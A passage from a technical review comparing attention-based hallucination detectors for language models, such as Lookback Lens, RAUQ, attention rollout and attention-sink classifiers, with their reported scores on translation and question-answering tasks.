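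Lookback Lens, one of the methods compared with RAUQ, comes closer to measuring source contribution. For each attention head, it compares the average attention to the prompt with the average attention to the text already generated, and a linear classifier learns how much weight to give each head. In a translation prompt without examples, most of the prompt is the source sentence, so this comparison resembles a source share computed from raw attention.

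The classifier had a rejection ratio of 0.61 on German–English translation when trained on that task, higher than RAUQ's 0.51. The ratio fell to about zero when the training data came from other tasks, mainly question answering and summarisation. The balance between prompt and output therefore contains information about translation quality, but the useful pattern is specific to the task. A translation service would need labelled translations to train such a detector, and results from question answering are a poor guide to how well it would work.

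Vazhentsev and colleagues also replaced RAUQ's attention weights with scores from a form of Integrated Gradients. This changed the rejection ratio from 0.394 to 0.389 on French–English and from 0.509 to 0.512 on German–English. Attribution scores gave no real advantage here, though they clearly helped Xu and colleagues' detector.

### Rollout and attention sinks in question answering

Two further detectors use ideas from contribution tracing, but their tests don't include translation. In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) replaced the single head in RAUQ with rollout. On question answering, AUROC rose in five of six models, by at most 0.008, and fell slightly in the sixth. Averaging the heads within each layer, without multiplying across layers, gave results within 0.002 of these in every model, so most of the gain came from using all the heads.

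Answers that contradict the text in the prompt or go beyond it are the errors most like translation hallucinations. In one test, Hajji and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 passages that contradicted themselves, so no answer was justified. RAUQ had an AUROC of 0.709, and rollout lowered it to 0.685. Replacing attention to the previous token with average attention to the prompt raised it to 0.722. Hajji and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ on some of the benchmarks they used for evaluation, so differences this small may not carry over to new data.

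Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, built a detector from attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little meaning. They trained a classifier on the strongest sinks in every attention head, using question-answering and mathematics tasks. The strongest sink was almost always in the prompt and was usually the beginning-of-text marker.

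If the beginning marker counts as part of the prompt, measuring source share from attention can make a model seem to rely heavily on the prompt while taking almost nothing from it. Binkowski and colleagues found that the attention sinks most useful to their classifier tended to have long value vectors. ALTI should assign the beginning marker a small contribution, as ALTI+ does with the end-of-sentence token.
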